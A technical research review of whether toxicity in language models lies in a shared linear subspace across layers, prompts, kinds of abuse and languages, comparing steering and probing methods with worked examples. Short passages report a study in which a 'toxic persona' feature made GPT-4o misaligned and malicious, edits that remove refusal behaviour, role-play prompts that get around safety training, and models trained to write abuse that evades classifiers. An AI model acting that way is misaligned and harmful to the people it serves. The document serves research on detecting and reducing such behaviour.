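Some evidence suggests that toxicity probes in different layers rely on the same information. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* predicts a probe's scores from individual features. The predictions remained accurate in all 25 layers for toxicity, while for truthfulness their accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. Since the toxicity scores depend mainly on early features for derogatory words, probes with quite different weights may be detecting the same words.

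### Neighbouring layers agree

The cosine similarities reported for GLOSS look much more like the Llama-3.1 results than the papers' conclusions suggest. In the 2025 preprint, Duan and colleagues compared the five directions in GPT-2 Medium with the highest bad-word scores. The cosines between these directions were close to 1, but the directions came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, so the comparison can't show that all 24 layers share a subspace. The 2026 paper maps the similarities across the layers of GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B. Directions from layers 13 and 14 nearly coincide in GPT-2, as do those from layers 20 and 21 in Qwen3. Other pairs are less similar, including some in which both directions promote toxic words. Duan and colleagues conclude that there are several distinct toxic directions, which together form the global subspace.

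The near-perfect agreement between neighbouring layers in GLOSS is better evidence of a shared subspace than agreement between residual-stream probes would be. The residual stream at layer 14 is the stream at layer 13 plus whatever one layer added, so probes on neighbouring layers will tend to agree for that reason alone. GLOSS takes its directions from the feed-forward outputs, which don't include the earlier stream. When two of these outputs differ in the same way between toxic and non-toxic text, two separate blocks are writing in the same direction.

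The results from the two data sets differ more at the end of the network. The Llama-3.1 probes become more similar in the late layers, while the top directions in the last layers of GPT-2 and Qwen3 promote letters, common words or formal vocabulary. This may be because the models are different, or because probes read the residual stream while the directions show what feed-forward blocks write to it. The stream can still carry a toxic signal at a late layer even if that layer's feed-forward block adds little to it.

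*Where Does Toxicity Live?* can't show whether layers share a toxic subspace, although its argument for intervening layer by layer may seem to contradict one. It scores the components of Qwen-2.5 by the L1 norm of a difference vector (the sum of its entries' absolute values), which measures the size of the difference but not its direction. Toxicity could be concentrated in a few layers that all write along the same direction, or spread evenly over layers that each use a different one.

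The cosines suggest that nearby layers share toxic directions, especially in the middle and upper part of the network, but not that every layer uses the same direction. They are compatible with a subspace of several dimensions that covers most of the toxic directions in those layers, though each layer may use only part of such a pooled subspace.

For example, suppose layers 1 to 10 of a model write toxicity along a direction a, and layers 11 to 20 write it along a perpendicular direction b. GLOSS would pool a and b into a plane and project that plane out of all 20 layers. No feed-forward block could then write toxicity, which would seem to support the global view. But each layer used only one of the two directions for toxicity, and removing the other may disrupt something else that layer does.

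Early layers seem to depend on the directions that GLOSS removes. In the preprint, applying the projection to Mistral from layer 2 onwards raised perplexity to 231.7, but leaving out layer 2 brought it down to 9.7. The 45 directions that Duan and colleagues call toxic must therefore serve an important function in layer 2 that has little to do with abuse, so the same subspace can represent different things in different layers.

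## Does one toxic subspace serve every prompt?

Removing a fixed subspace from a layer only helps with prompts that lead to abuse along directions in that subspace, and different prompts may use different directions. If a prompt is a string of insults, the model can continue it by copying, mostly through attention. The prompt "So, I'm starting to think she's full" contains nothing abusive to copy, and the model produces the swearword by completing an idiom. An argument about politics may lead to abuse in another way. Just before the abusive word, the model could be using the same few directions in all these cases, or different ones in each.

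ProFS and GLOSS derived their subspaces from 500 sentence pairs and lowered toxicity on web prompts from other sources. Something in those subspaces is therefore common to many prompts, though we can't tell how much from the average scores.

### The angles between two subspaces

The most direct test would estimate one toxic subspace from abusive prompts and another from neutral prompts that end in abuse, then measure how far apart the two are. Comparing their directions one by one can mislead, because SVD may describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. Principal angles avoid this problem. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Björck and Golub (1973). If the k columns of V_A are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and those of V_B span the second, then the SVD

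V_AᵀV_B = R diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θₖ) Qᵀ

yields k angles between 0° and 90°. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among vectors perpendicular to those already matched. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction completely, and an angle near 90° means that one of them has a direction the other lacks.

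Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, but all the vectors in this example are zero after the third coordinate. Abusive prompts give the directions

a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 0),

and neutral prompts give

b₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b₂ ≈ (−0.4, 0.3, 0.87).

The abusive-prompt and neutral-prompt subspaces share one direction exactly, because b₁ lies in the plane of a₁ and a₂. Comparing the vectors in pairs doesn't reveal this, since no a has a cosine above 0.8 with any b. The matrix of dot products has rows (0.6, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.3). Its columns are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.5, so those lengths are its singular values, and the principal angles are 0° and 60°. Projecting out the abusive-prompt subspace would remove everything that neutral prompts produce along b₁ but leave 75% of the squared length of anything they produce along b₂.

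*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the angles by their average squared cosine. In this example, the average is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected value is k/d, which here is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

That baseline matters because even random subspaces can be separated by angles well below 90°. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced a model's activations to 200 dimensions, then compared ten-dimensional subspaces for its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The average angle between them was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, and random subspaces averaged 79.1°.

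A test for toxicity would also need an upper baseline, which could be the overlap between subspaces computed from two random halves of the same prompt set. Uppaal and colleagues found that this kind of agreement is very high for ProFS. If the subspaces from abusive and neutral prompts overlapped much less than that, sampling noise probably wouldn't explain the difference.

As far as I know, nobody has published this comparison for toxic prompts. The nearest experiment, by Sharma and colleagues, concerns refusal. They wrote matched prompts for five categories of request that chat models may refuse, including harmful, deceptive and copyright-related ones, and estimated a two-dimensional subspace for each category. The subspaces overlapped heavily at first. After Sharma and colleagues removed the two directions most correlated with the model's choice between refusing and complying, the remaining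 overlaps ranged from low to high. The initial similarity was therefore largely due to the choice common to all five categories.

A toxicity version of the refusal study would face a similar problem. If abusive and neutral prompts lead to the same swearwords, their subspaces will overlap in the directions that promote those words, even if the model arrives at them differently. One remedy would be to project the output embeddings of common swearwords out of both sets of differences before comparing them. The refusal study also subtracts each category's average difference before applying SVD. A toxicity version should skip this step, as ProFS does.

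Overlap between two subspaces also doesn't determine how removing one will affect the other category. When Sharma and colleagues projected out one category's subspace, the model's decisions on other categories often changed about as much as its decisions on that category. But some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, and some with low overlap affected each other strongly. This may be partly because they excluded the decision directions when measuring overlap but included them in the subspaces they removed. A test for toxicity would remove the abusive-prompt subspace and compare the drop in toxicity on neutral prompts with the drop from removing the neutral prompts' own subspace, then do the same in reverse.

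### Evidence from other datasets

Some studies have tested whether a direction found on one dataset works on another, mostly for detecting harmful requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fitted directions on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on two others. Averaged over 12 models, the AUROC against ordinary instructions was 0.992 on the original collection and about 0.96 on the new ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), however, a decision threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. So one direction can rank prompts from several sources quite well, but it does so partly by their wording. These detection results don't establish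 whether a model writes abuse along one direction.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that its steering method reduces toxic output on both RealToxicityPrompts and Jigsaw comments. On Jigsaw, it lowered toxicity in Llama-3.2-1B from 8.42% to 0.06%, while perplexity rose from 17.88 to 21.07. This is evidence for a shared subspace only if the direction stays fixed between datasets, because a method that refits its direction each time could do equally well with two unrelated directions. The transfer experiment by Duan and colleagues can't show whether prompts share a subspace either, since it averages over sentences and so removes any variation between prompts.

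Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, start from the opposite assumption, that toxic language is too varied for one direction. They steer selected attention heads in two ways. The global version adds the same vector for every input, computed from the average difference between non-toxic and toxic sentences. The local version finds the examples whose activations are most similar to the current input and averages only their differences, giving the closest examples the most weight. It then mixes the result with the global vector:

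v_mix = (1 − λ)v_local + λv_global.

Setting λ = 1 applies the same shift to every prompt, while λ = 0 gives each prompt its own. If small values of λ work best, the useful direction varies with the input. Otherwise, a local average would only be noisier, because it uses fewer examples.

Local vectors can outperform a global vector even when prompts share a toxic subspace. Suppose prompts about politics lead to abuse along a direction a, and sexual prompts along a perpendicular direction b. The global vector points midway between a and b and fits neither kind of prompt well, so local vectors will do better. But projecting out the plane of a and b would work for both kinds of prompt. An easy check is to apply SVD to the local vectors of many prompts. If a few directions accounted for most of their variation, the prompts would have different toxic directions inside one small subspace.

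*From Directions to Cones* (2025) looked for a toxicity direction with ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,000 toxic and benign statements about minority groups, but could not obtain a valid linear one. The first candidate was the difference between the class averages. Removing it stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still wouldn't write toxic text. Removing a second direction, found by comparing a model that writes toxic text with one that doesn't, made the output unintelligible. I wouldn't read much into this failure, because the first direction seems to have captured refusal, and trying to make a cautious model toxic is quite different from making an unaligned model less toxic.

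### Toxic tokens and their gradients

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, a February 2026 preprint by Singh and colleagues, is the study most explicitly about prompts. Its motivation is that filtering prompts isn't enough, because harmless-looking prompts can lead to abuse. The method has three steps.

1. The model continues the 2,000 toxic prompts for up to 20 tokens each, and masking identifies the toxic tokens, which are those that lower the classifier's score by at least 0.5 when masked.
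2. For each toxic token y, Singh and colleagues compute the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the final-layer hidden state h. This is the direction in which a small change to h would raise the token's log-probability fastest. They scale each gradient to length 1, stack the gradients in a matrix G and apply SVD. The top 1,024 directions form the toxic subspace.
3. While the model generates text, they replace h with h − βPh, where P is the projection onto that subspace and β is between 0 and 1. The projection is complete if β is 1, and with β = 0.5 half of the component remains.

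The table shows the results on the challenge prompts, with perplexity on WikiText. The number of dimensions is a property of each model's architecture.

| Model | Dimensions of h | β | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.5 | 50.39% | 31.39% | 7.71 | 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 4,096 | 0.6 | 39.29% | 25.94% | 8.96 | 12.18 |
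| GPT-J-6B | 4,096 | 0.3 | 50.89% | 36.21% | 13.35 | 15.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0.1 | 54.25% | 53.93% | 30.01 | 30.16 |

The edit removes 38% of the toxicity in Mistral-7B when applied at the last layer, where Singh and colleagues found removal most effective. It also raises perplexity by 19% in that model and by 36% in the fine-tuned version. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tasks hardly changes in any of the models.

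The masking step favours words whose removal alone sharply lowers the toxicity score. Suppose a continuation calls someone an idiot and a liar and scores 0.95. If masking either word still leaves a score of 0.9, neither counts as toxic, and the continuation contributes nothing to the subspace. The threshold therefore excludes much of the abuse that is spread over several words, even though Singh and colleagues score the whole continuation and criticise earlier work for tying toxicity to individual words when it often depends on context. They report that varying the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 changes toxicity by at most 0.3 points, which suggests that words with a large effect dominate the subspace across that range.

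### What the gradients contain

One can work out what this gradient is. If h is the vector that the output matrix receives, as in the paper's formulas, the score of each token w is e_w·h, where e_w is its output embedding. Then

log p(y) = e_y·h − log Σ exp(e_w·h),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The gradient of the first term is e_y. The gradient of the second is the average embedding of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so

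g = e_y − Σ p(w)e_w.

The sum includes y itself. Taking that term out gives

g = (1 − p(y))(e_y − ē),

where ē is the weighted average embedding of the other tokens. Scaling g to length 1 removes the factor 1 − p(y). Every row of G therefore points from the average alternative to the toxic token.

In a toy example, a vocabulary has three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings: a swearword at (0, 3), "it" at (2, 0) and "the" at (1, 0). After one prompt, the tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the average embedding is (1.3, 0.6) and the gradient for the swearword is (−1.3, 2.4). After a very different prompt, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the gradient is (−0.9, 2.4). The cosine between the two gradients is 0.99.

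Two prompts that lead to the same swearword would give nearly the same gradients, even if one were a string of insults, the other were a neutral sentence, and different neurons produced the word in each case, because the gradients depend on the prompt only through the token probabilities. A subspace made from these gradients largely describes which words are toxic and where those words are in the output matrix. If someone estimated the subspace separately from abusive and neutral prompts and found a small principal angle between the two estimates, this would mainly show that both sets of continuations end in the same words.

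This explains how a subspace built only from prompts scored as toxic can work on a neutral one. In one printed example, the unedited Mistral completes the prompt about someone being "full" with a swearword and scores 0.9329. After the edit, it writes "of it" and continues about economic experts, scoring 0.0006. Singh and colleagues don't report results separately for toxic and neutral prompts, so it isn't clear how typical this is. They also took the test prompts from the same dataset as the 2,000 used to build the subspace, and they don't mention keeping the two sets apart.

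Other results also suggest that much of what these edits remove is vocabulary. Yang and colleagues got most of their effect with a direction built from the embeddings of ten words. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that toxicity steering vectors from one size of GPT-2 usually work about as well in another, and attributes this to the models' similarly arranged output embeddings. When a vector is transferred from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Medium, the tokens nearest to it include insults.

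One subspace can serve every prompt in the limited sense of making swearwords less likely. All continuations go through the same output matrix, so a change there works regardless of how the model arrived at those words. This doesn't show whether prompts share toxic directions in the middle layers, where a model might still distinguish an insult from an idiom.

### 1,024 directions in a space of 1,024

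In Mistral and GPT-J, 1,024 directions are a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would contain a quarter of the squared length of a typical vector. Singh and colleagues took the number from EigenShift and used it for every model. Neither their paper nor the EigenShift paper includes a comparison with random directions. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, ProFS, which removes only ten directions per layer, brought Mistral-7B to 34.78% with a perplexity of 8.94. Getting nearly the same result therefore doesn't seem to require removing a quarter of the space.

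Many of the 1,024 directions probably have little to do with abuse. Common swearwords and insults account for far fewer than 1,024 tokens, so much of the variation in G must come from ē, the average of the alternatives, which are mostly ordinary words. Removing those directions would probably raise perplexity.

In GPT-2 Medium, the hidden state has exactly 1,024 dimensions. If the gradients span all of them, P is the identity matrix and the edit becomes

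h′ = h − βh = 0.9h.

This multiplies every token's score by 0.9 and leaves their order unchanged. A model that always picks the most likely token would write the same text, and one that samples would become slightly more random. If the final normalisation comes after the edit, that difference largely disappears. With this edit, the "toxic subspace" would be the whole space, so every prompt would share it trivially.

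Whether the gradients fill the space depends on the number of toxic tokens, because the rank of G can't exceed its number of rows. Singh and colleagues don't report how many there were. If about half of GPT-2's 2,000 continuations contained one decisive word, there would be close to 1,000, so the gradients may fall slightly short of filling the space. The edit would then shrink h by 10% in most directions and leave it unchanged in the rest, which is not very different from shrinking all of h by 10%.

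Toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell only from 54.25% to 53.93%, and perplexity barely changed, as one would expect if the edit did almost nothing. Singh and colleagues instead suggest that smaller models lack the representational capacity for this kind of control. I doubt it, because ProFS reduced the same model's toxicity to 24.49% in the same comparison. The edit was also weak, since β = 0.1 would leave 90% of any toxic component in place even if the subspace were perfect, compared with 50% in Mistral. Repeating the experiment on GPT-2 Medium with 50 directions and β = 0.5 would help show whether limited capacity contributed to the result.

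### Features that fire only in some contexts

A subspace estimate pools many prompts and can't show which of them use which direction. Sparse autoencoders can, at least roughly, because they describe each activation separately. In the form that Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, use, an autoencoder turns an activation x with d dimensions into a much longer list of N non-negative numbers, then reconstructs x from them:

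f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec,

where σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few non-zero entries. Each entry of f(x) is a feature, and it "fires" if it is above zero. The corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Since N is much larger than d, the dictionary has room for many specialised directions that apply to only some prompts.

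Goyal and colleagues used published autoencoders for layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 Small and layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. To find toxic features, they ran a list of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each autoencoder. They selected the five features that activated most strongly and, separately, the ten that activated on the most terms. They then used automatically written descriptions to discard irrelevant features by hand, which left three to eight per layer for each criterion. This procedure finds features for bad words, and they acknowledge that it may miss features for abuse that depends on context.

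The first intervention sets the chosen features to zero. This lowered the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. The others subtract a multiple of the features' directions from the residual stream, and they differ in where they do it:

- Constant steering changes every token of every input. Goyal and colleagues tried one feature at a time and reported the best.
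- Per-input steering changes all the tokens of an input, but only if a toxic feature fires on at least one of them. It uses the feature that fires most strongly.
- Per-token steering changes only the tokens on which a toxic feature fires.

The push is the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data, multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Constant steering with a single feature at the highest strength reduced Gemma's toxicity to 0.11 and left the text about as fluent as before. In GPT-2, steering with one layer-5 feature brought toxicity close to zero, but at strengths of 1.5 and above, almost all the output was incoherent, according to a language model that judged 250 samples.

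Constant steering, like subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 in GPT-2 Medium, works whether or not the feature is active, so its success doesn't show that all toxic prompts use one feature. Setting features to zero tests this better, and its modest effect suggests that much of the toxicity reaches the output without the chosen features.

Per-token steering gives the best clue about whether a few features cover most prompts, because it can only help if a toxic feature fires somewhere in the text. At layer 20 of Gemma, it was nearly as effective as constant steering, so at least one of the few chosen features must have been active for most of the test prompts. That may be because many of these prompts already contain swearwords. In GPT-2, per-token steering left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering, so changing tokens on which no chosen feature was active mattered there.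 Testing per-token steering separately on abusive and neutral prompts would show whether the features that fire on swearing in a prompt also fire just before the model swears in response to a neutral one.

Goyal and colleagues also plotted how often two of their best features, one in each model, fire on general text. Both were non-zero less than 0.5% of the time. Abuse is rare in general text, so even a feature that fired on every toxic sentence would rarely fire there, and the low rates don't show that these features belong to particular contexts. The relevant figure is the share of toxic continuations on which each feature fires, which the paper doesn't give.

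The choice of feature can greatly affect how much toxicity falls. At layer 10 of Gemma, the best feature from the frequency list brought toxicity down to 0.11 at full strength, while the best from the activation list brought it down only to 0.32. At layer 20, two different features brought it down to 0.11 and 0.12. As with sets of toxic neurons, different selection rules can pick out different components, sometimes with nearly the same effect.

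The number of toxic features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Gemma has autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the same layers, and the larger ones tend to split a broad feature into several narrower ones. Constant steering with the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average with the larger dictionaries than with the smaller ones. When Goyal and colleagues instead subtracted the sum of all the layer's toxic features, the gap shrank to 0.01. Subtracting the sum is also a stronger intervention, since four perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one twice as long, so this doesn't prove that the narrow features are exactly the pieces of the broad one. But toxicity in the same model looked more local with the larger dictionary. Features that each fire in a few contexts could therefore still lie in one small subspace, and testing this would require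 measuring the span of their directions.

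## Do swearing, threats and veiled hate share one subspace, and does it hold across languages?

Goyal and colleagues looked for toxic features by running a list of bad words through an autoencoder, a method well suited to finding features for swearing. Much of the other evidence for a shared toxic subspace also depends on swearing. A subspace could work in every layer and for every prompt and still capture little except profanity. Removing it would then do nothing about politely worded threats or contempt for a minority expressed without slurs.

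### How swearing can stand in for toxicity

Profanity can enter an experiment through the example sentences, the choice of directions or the scoring. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji use pairs of example sentences that differ only in the few words a classifier rated most toxic, often a single insult. SVD on these differences will mostly return what insulting words have in common. Duan and colleagues rank directions by how many bad words are among each direction's top tokens, so they discard any direction that carries hostility without promoting those words.

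The scoring has the same bias. The masking step in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* will miss most veiled hate, because such hate seldom depends on one token and classifiers often overlook it. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that standard classifiers do worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate, and that models can be trained with reinforcement learning to write implicit abuse that evades these classifiers. An edit that leaves such abuse in place will still get a good score if the classifier misses it.

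Each of these choices is defensible, since much online abuse is swearing. But they all favour that kind of toxicity, so the initial bias can't be detected from a low final score.

A small example shows how this can make different kinds of toxicity look related. Suppose activations have three dimensions, for profanity, threat and veiled contempt. A classifier's score is 0.2 × profanity + 0.1 × threat + 0.05 × veiled contempt. A researcher has found only the profanity direction, (1, 0, 0), and projects it out.

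| Continuation | Activation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing insult | (4, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Threat with swearing | (3, 2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Threat without swearing | (0, 4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Veiled hate | (0, 0, 4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average score falls from 0.55 to 0.20, a drop of 64%. When the results are sorted by category, the average for threats still halves, from 0.6 to 0.3, because one of the two threats has lost its swearwords. Neither threat has become less threatening, so the drop does not show that insults and threats share a subspace.

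To avoid this, researchers could vary swearing and hostility separately. "That was a bloody good film" contains swearing but no hostility, and "I know where your children go to school" can be a threat without swearing. One set of pairs would differ only in swearing and another only in hostility, and each set would give a direction. If removing the swearing direction also made threats without swearing rarer, as judged by human readers, swearing and hostility would have a component in common.

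### A probe that depends on derogatory words

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* shows that a carefully designed dataset can still produce a probe for bad words. Palit, Draye and colleagues trained toxicity probes on each layer of Gemma-2-2B with ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with detoxified paraphrases. Each probe was the difference between the average last-token activations of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 detoxified sentences. With a correction for covariance, the layer-22 probe classified 90.0% of held-out sentences correctly.

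The paper argues that because both sentences in a pair have the same topic, the probe can't rely on topical keywords and must isolate the intent to harm. Matching the topic does remove that confound, but it makes abusive vocabulary a worse one, because vocabulary is then the main difference between a toxic sentence and its polite paraphrase.

To find out what the probe's score depends on, Palit and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder reconstructs the blocks' output, and its features can contribute to later layers as well as their own. They traced the probe's score back through these features in 100 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded which of the 100 most active features were present and used this to predict how far the score was above or below the probe's threshold. The rank correlation between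 predicted and actual values was above 0.66 in every layer and peaked at 0.86 in layer 10.

Two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to words that insult someone's intelligence or sanity, the other to strong expletives and slurs. Each was active in about half the prompts, and when either was active, the predicted score moved by more than 17 points, enough to change the probe's classification. First-layer features get context from only one attention block, so they probably can't do much to distinguish an insult from a quotation or a joke.

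The labels for these features are uncertain, because the expletive feature also appears in most of the film-review prompts. Gemma may still have a broader representation of hostility even though the probe relies on slurs, because this training set didn't require the probe to use one.

The same study also listed the features that most influenced the probe's score and those that most influenced the next token. Removing the features found only on the probe's list cut its average score from 102.52 to 41.28 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing those found only on the token's list changed that token every time, but lowered the probe's score by just 0.70. The paper concludes that recognising toxicity and generating text use separate mechanisms. The separation is partly a result of the method, since each list contains only the features with the most influence on its own target.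 Removing the features on both lists also had large effects, lowering the score by 66.02 and changing the token in 38% of cases. The experiment didn't measure whether the model went on to write abuse, so it can't show which features produce abuse.

### One vector for each category

If different kinds of toxicity have different directions, an edit that chooses among several directions should work better than one that always uses the same direction. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) tested this on GPT-2 Large. They trained separate probe vectors on the Jigsaw comments for insults, identity hate, obscenity and threats, and a fifth for toxic comments with none of these labels. They hypothesized that a single probe mostly learns the common categories and so misses the rare ones.

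At each generation step, DAPI averages the last-layer hidden states of all tokens so far and finds the probe vector with the highest cosine similarity to that average. It then subtracts a multiple of this vector from the newest token's last-layer hidden state. If the highest cosine similarity is negative, it changes nothing.

The five vectors were moderately similar, with an average cosine of 0.36, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in a space of this size. The most similar pair was insults and obscenity, at 0.76, and the least similar was threats and "other", at 0.15. Cho and colleagues then retrained the probes with a penalty on similarity. The cosine between threats and insults fell from 0.25 to 0.02, and between threats and obscenity from 0.18 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. So a probe can detect threats almost as well without the part it shares with insults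 and swearing. The cosine between insults and obscenity was still 0.71, but those two probes had many of the same training examples, because a Jigsaw comment can have several labels and an insult with a swearword in it would normally get both.

The top tokens of the retrained threat vector are "kill", "stabbing" and "murdering", which suggests that it captures something other than swearing. The top tokens of the identity-hate vector are "homosexuals", "gays" and "lesbians", which name groups rather than abuse them. Subtracting this vector would make the model less likely to mention these people at all. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that current methods can suppress legitimate identity-related expression.

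On the challenge prompts, DAPI lowered toxicity from 0.415 to 0.089 and hardly changed perplexity. A single probe vector lowered toxicity to 0.224. The next table shows results by prompt category for a simpler version of DAPI that uses a fixed multiple of the chosen vector.

| Category | Training comments | Unedited | Single vector | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 8,449 | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
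| Insult | 7,877 | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 478 | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

Separate vectors removed 70% of the toxicity for identity hate and 72% for threats, while the single vector removed 32% and 41%. The single vector was learned mostly from insults and obscenity but still removed a substantial part of the toxicity in both of these rare categories, so Cho and colleagues overstate the result when they say it failed on them. The imbalance in the training data can't fully explain the gap either, because insults are common in that data and separate vectors still raised the reduction for insults from 47% to 71%.

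The rows of the table don't correspond exactly to kinds of abuse. Cho and colleagues sorted prompts by their highest-scoring Perspective category but scored the continuations for overall toxicity, so if the model continues a threatening prompt with swearing, this counts in the threat row. They also put profane prompts under "insult" and sexual ones under "obscene", although the top tokens of the obscenity vector are mostly swearwords. This mismatch may be why the obscene row improved least.

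Two other results in the paper suggest that choosing the right category matters less than it seems. When Cho and colleagues dropped the "other" vector and kept only the four named categories, toxicity rose to 0.274, which is worse than with a single vector. Perplexity in that experiment matched the unedited model's to four decimal places, so the method probably never selected any of the four vectors on WikiText. The "other" vector may account for much of the reduction in toxicity by acting as a general toxicity direction in contexts that resemble none of the named categories.

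In the second experiment, they subtracted a weighted sum of all five vectors instead of the best match, with weights from a softmax over the cosines. Toxicity was 0.106, not much higher than 0.089. A softmax gives almost equal weights to cosines this similar. For example, cosines of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 become weights of 0.23, 0.21, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.17. Unless the method scales the cosines first, the weighted sum is close to a fixed average of the five vectors. One direction that weights each category equally would then achieve most of DAPI's effect, and the single probe's main problem would be its training data, as Cho and colleagues suspected.

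DAPI also does not intervene when the context looks harmless, which keeps perplexity low and allows stronger intervention elsewhere. A fair comparison would use the same rule and strength with a single probe trained on equal numbers of examples from each category. Even if the categories do need separate directions, five vectors span at most five dimensions, so one projection could remove them all.

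### Looking for veiled hate in ToxiGen

None of DAPI's categories isolates hate that contains no abusive words, but ToxiGen does, since its toxic statements about minority groups are mostly implicit. A working toxicity direction from ToxiGen would be good evidence that models represent something broader than profanity, but *From Directions to Cones* failed to find one.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues wanted to build a concept cone for toxicity, as they had for true and false statements. A concept cone is a set of directions whose non-negative combinations all have the same kind of effect on the model. Their method needs a working direction to generate training targets, so they could not train a cone after both of their candidate directions for toxicity failed. They describe the failure in a short appendix and give no numbers.

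Refusal is a plausible rival explanation. The paper's main experiments use models tuned to decline harmful requests, so the average difference between hateful and benign statements will include a refusal component. Removing that difference ended outright refusals but still didn't lead to toxic text, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers a possible reason. If a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, an edit can remove the usual form of refusal but leave the information about harm, which may lead the model to decline in some other way.

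The negative result may also come from a flaw in the method. Yu and colleagues failed to find a meaningful cone for sentiment too, although earlier work had found that models represent sentiment linearly. Because the method missed a direction that was already known, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

A linear classifier can detect veiled hate. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tests a linear probe on the output of NV-Embed, a model that turns text into vectors. On the ToxiGen dataset, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only two percentage points below that of a fully fine-tuned NV-Embed. As with other probes, this doesn't show that a model uses the same direction when it generates text.

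A toxicity direction derived from ToxiGen could also encode which group a statement is about. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained race and ethnicity probes on this dataset in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were about 75% accurate, and their top tokens were largely the names of groups and countries. This is expected of probes trained to detect race, but it shows that the information is easily available. If a sample contained more hateful statements about some groups than about others, a toxicity probe could use the group as a shortcut. Pairing hateful and benign statements about the same group would prevent this.

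Work on harmful requests also provides some evidence that models represent different kinds of harm separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* estimates a harmfulness direction for each risk category and finds that the directions differ, most clearly in the newer models it tested, Qwen2 and Llama 3. These directions concern what a user asks for, so the finding may not apply to abusive wording.

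### A feature for a toxic character

An OpenAI study found a broadly shared feature that seems to represent a kind of character more than a kind of language. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why GPT-4o starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance. They compared its activations before and after this training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features at the middle layer. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. The feature responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and also to prompts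 that try to get around safety training by asking the model to play a role. Its top tokens include "killing", "attackers" and "assault", but no common swearwords. The study measured malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice, but didn't test whether the model became ruder. Steering with the feature produced more illegal recommendations but didn't increase factual errors. Nine other features also had strong effects, several of them related to sarcasm. Their directions were more alike than those of random features, but not identical.

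### English training in 17 languages

The best starting point for languages is *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, which tests whether training in English reduces toxicity in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train models on only the English sentence pairs from Lee's group. They then tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts per language that professionals either translated from RealToxicityPrompts or wrote to elicit culture-specific abuse. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over 17 languages, and the continuations' perplexity, measured by a separate multilingual model.

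| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.56 | 25.38 |
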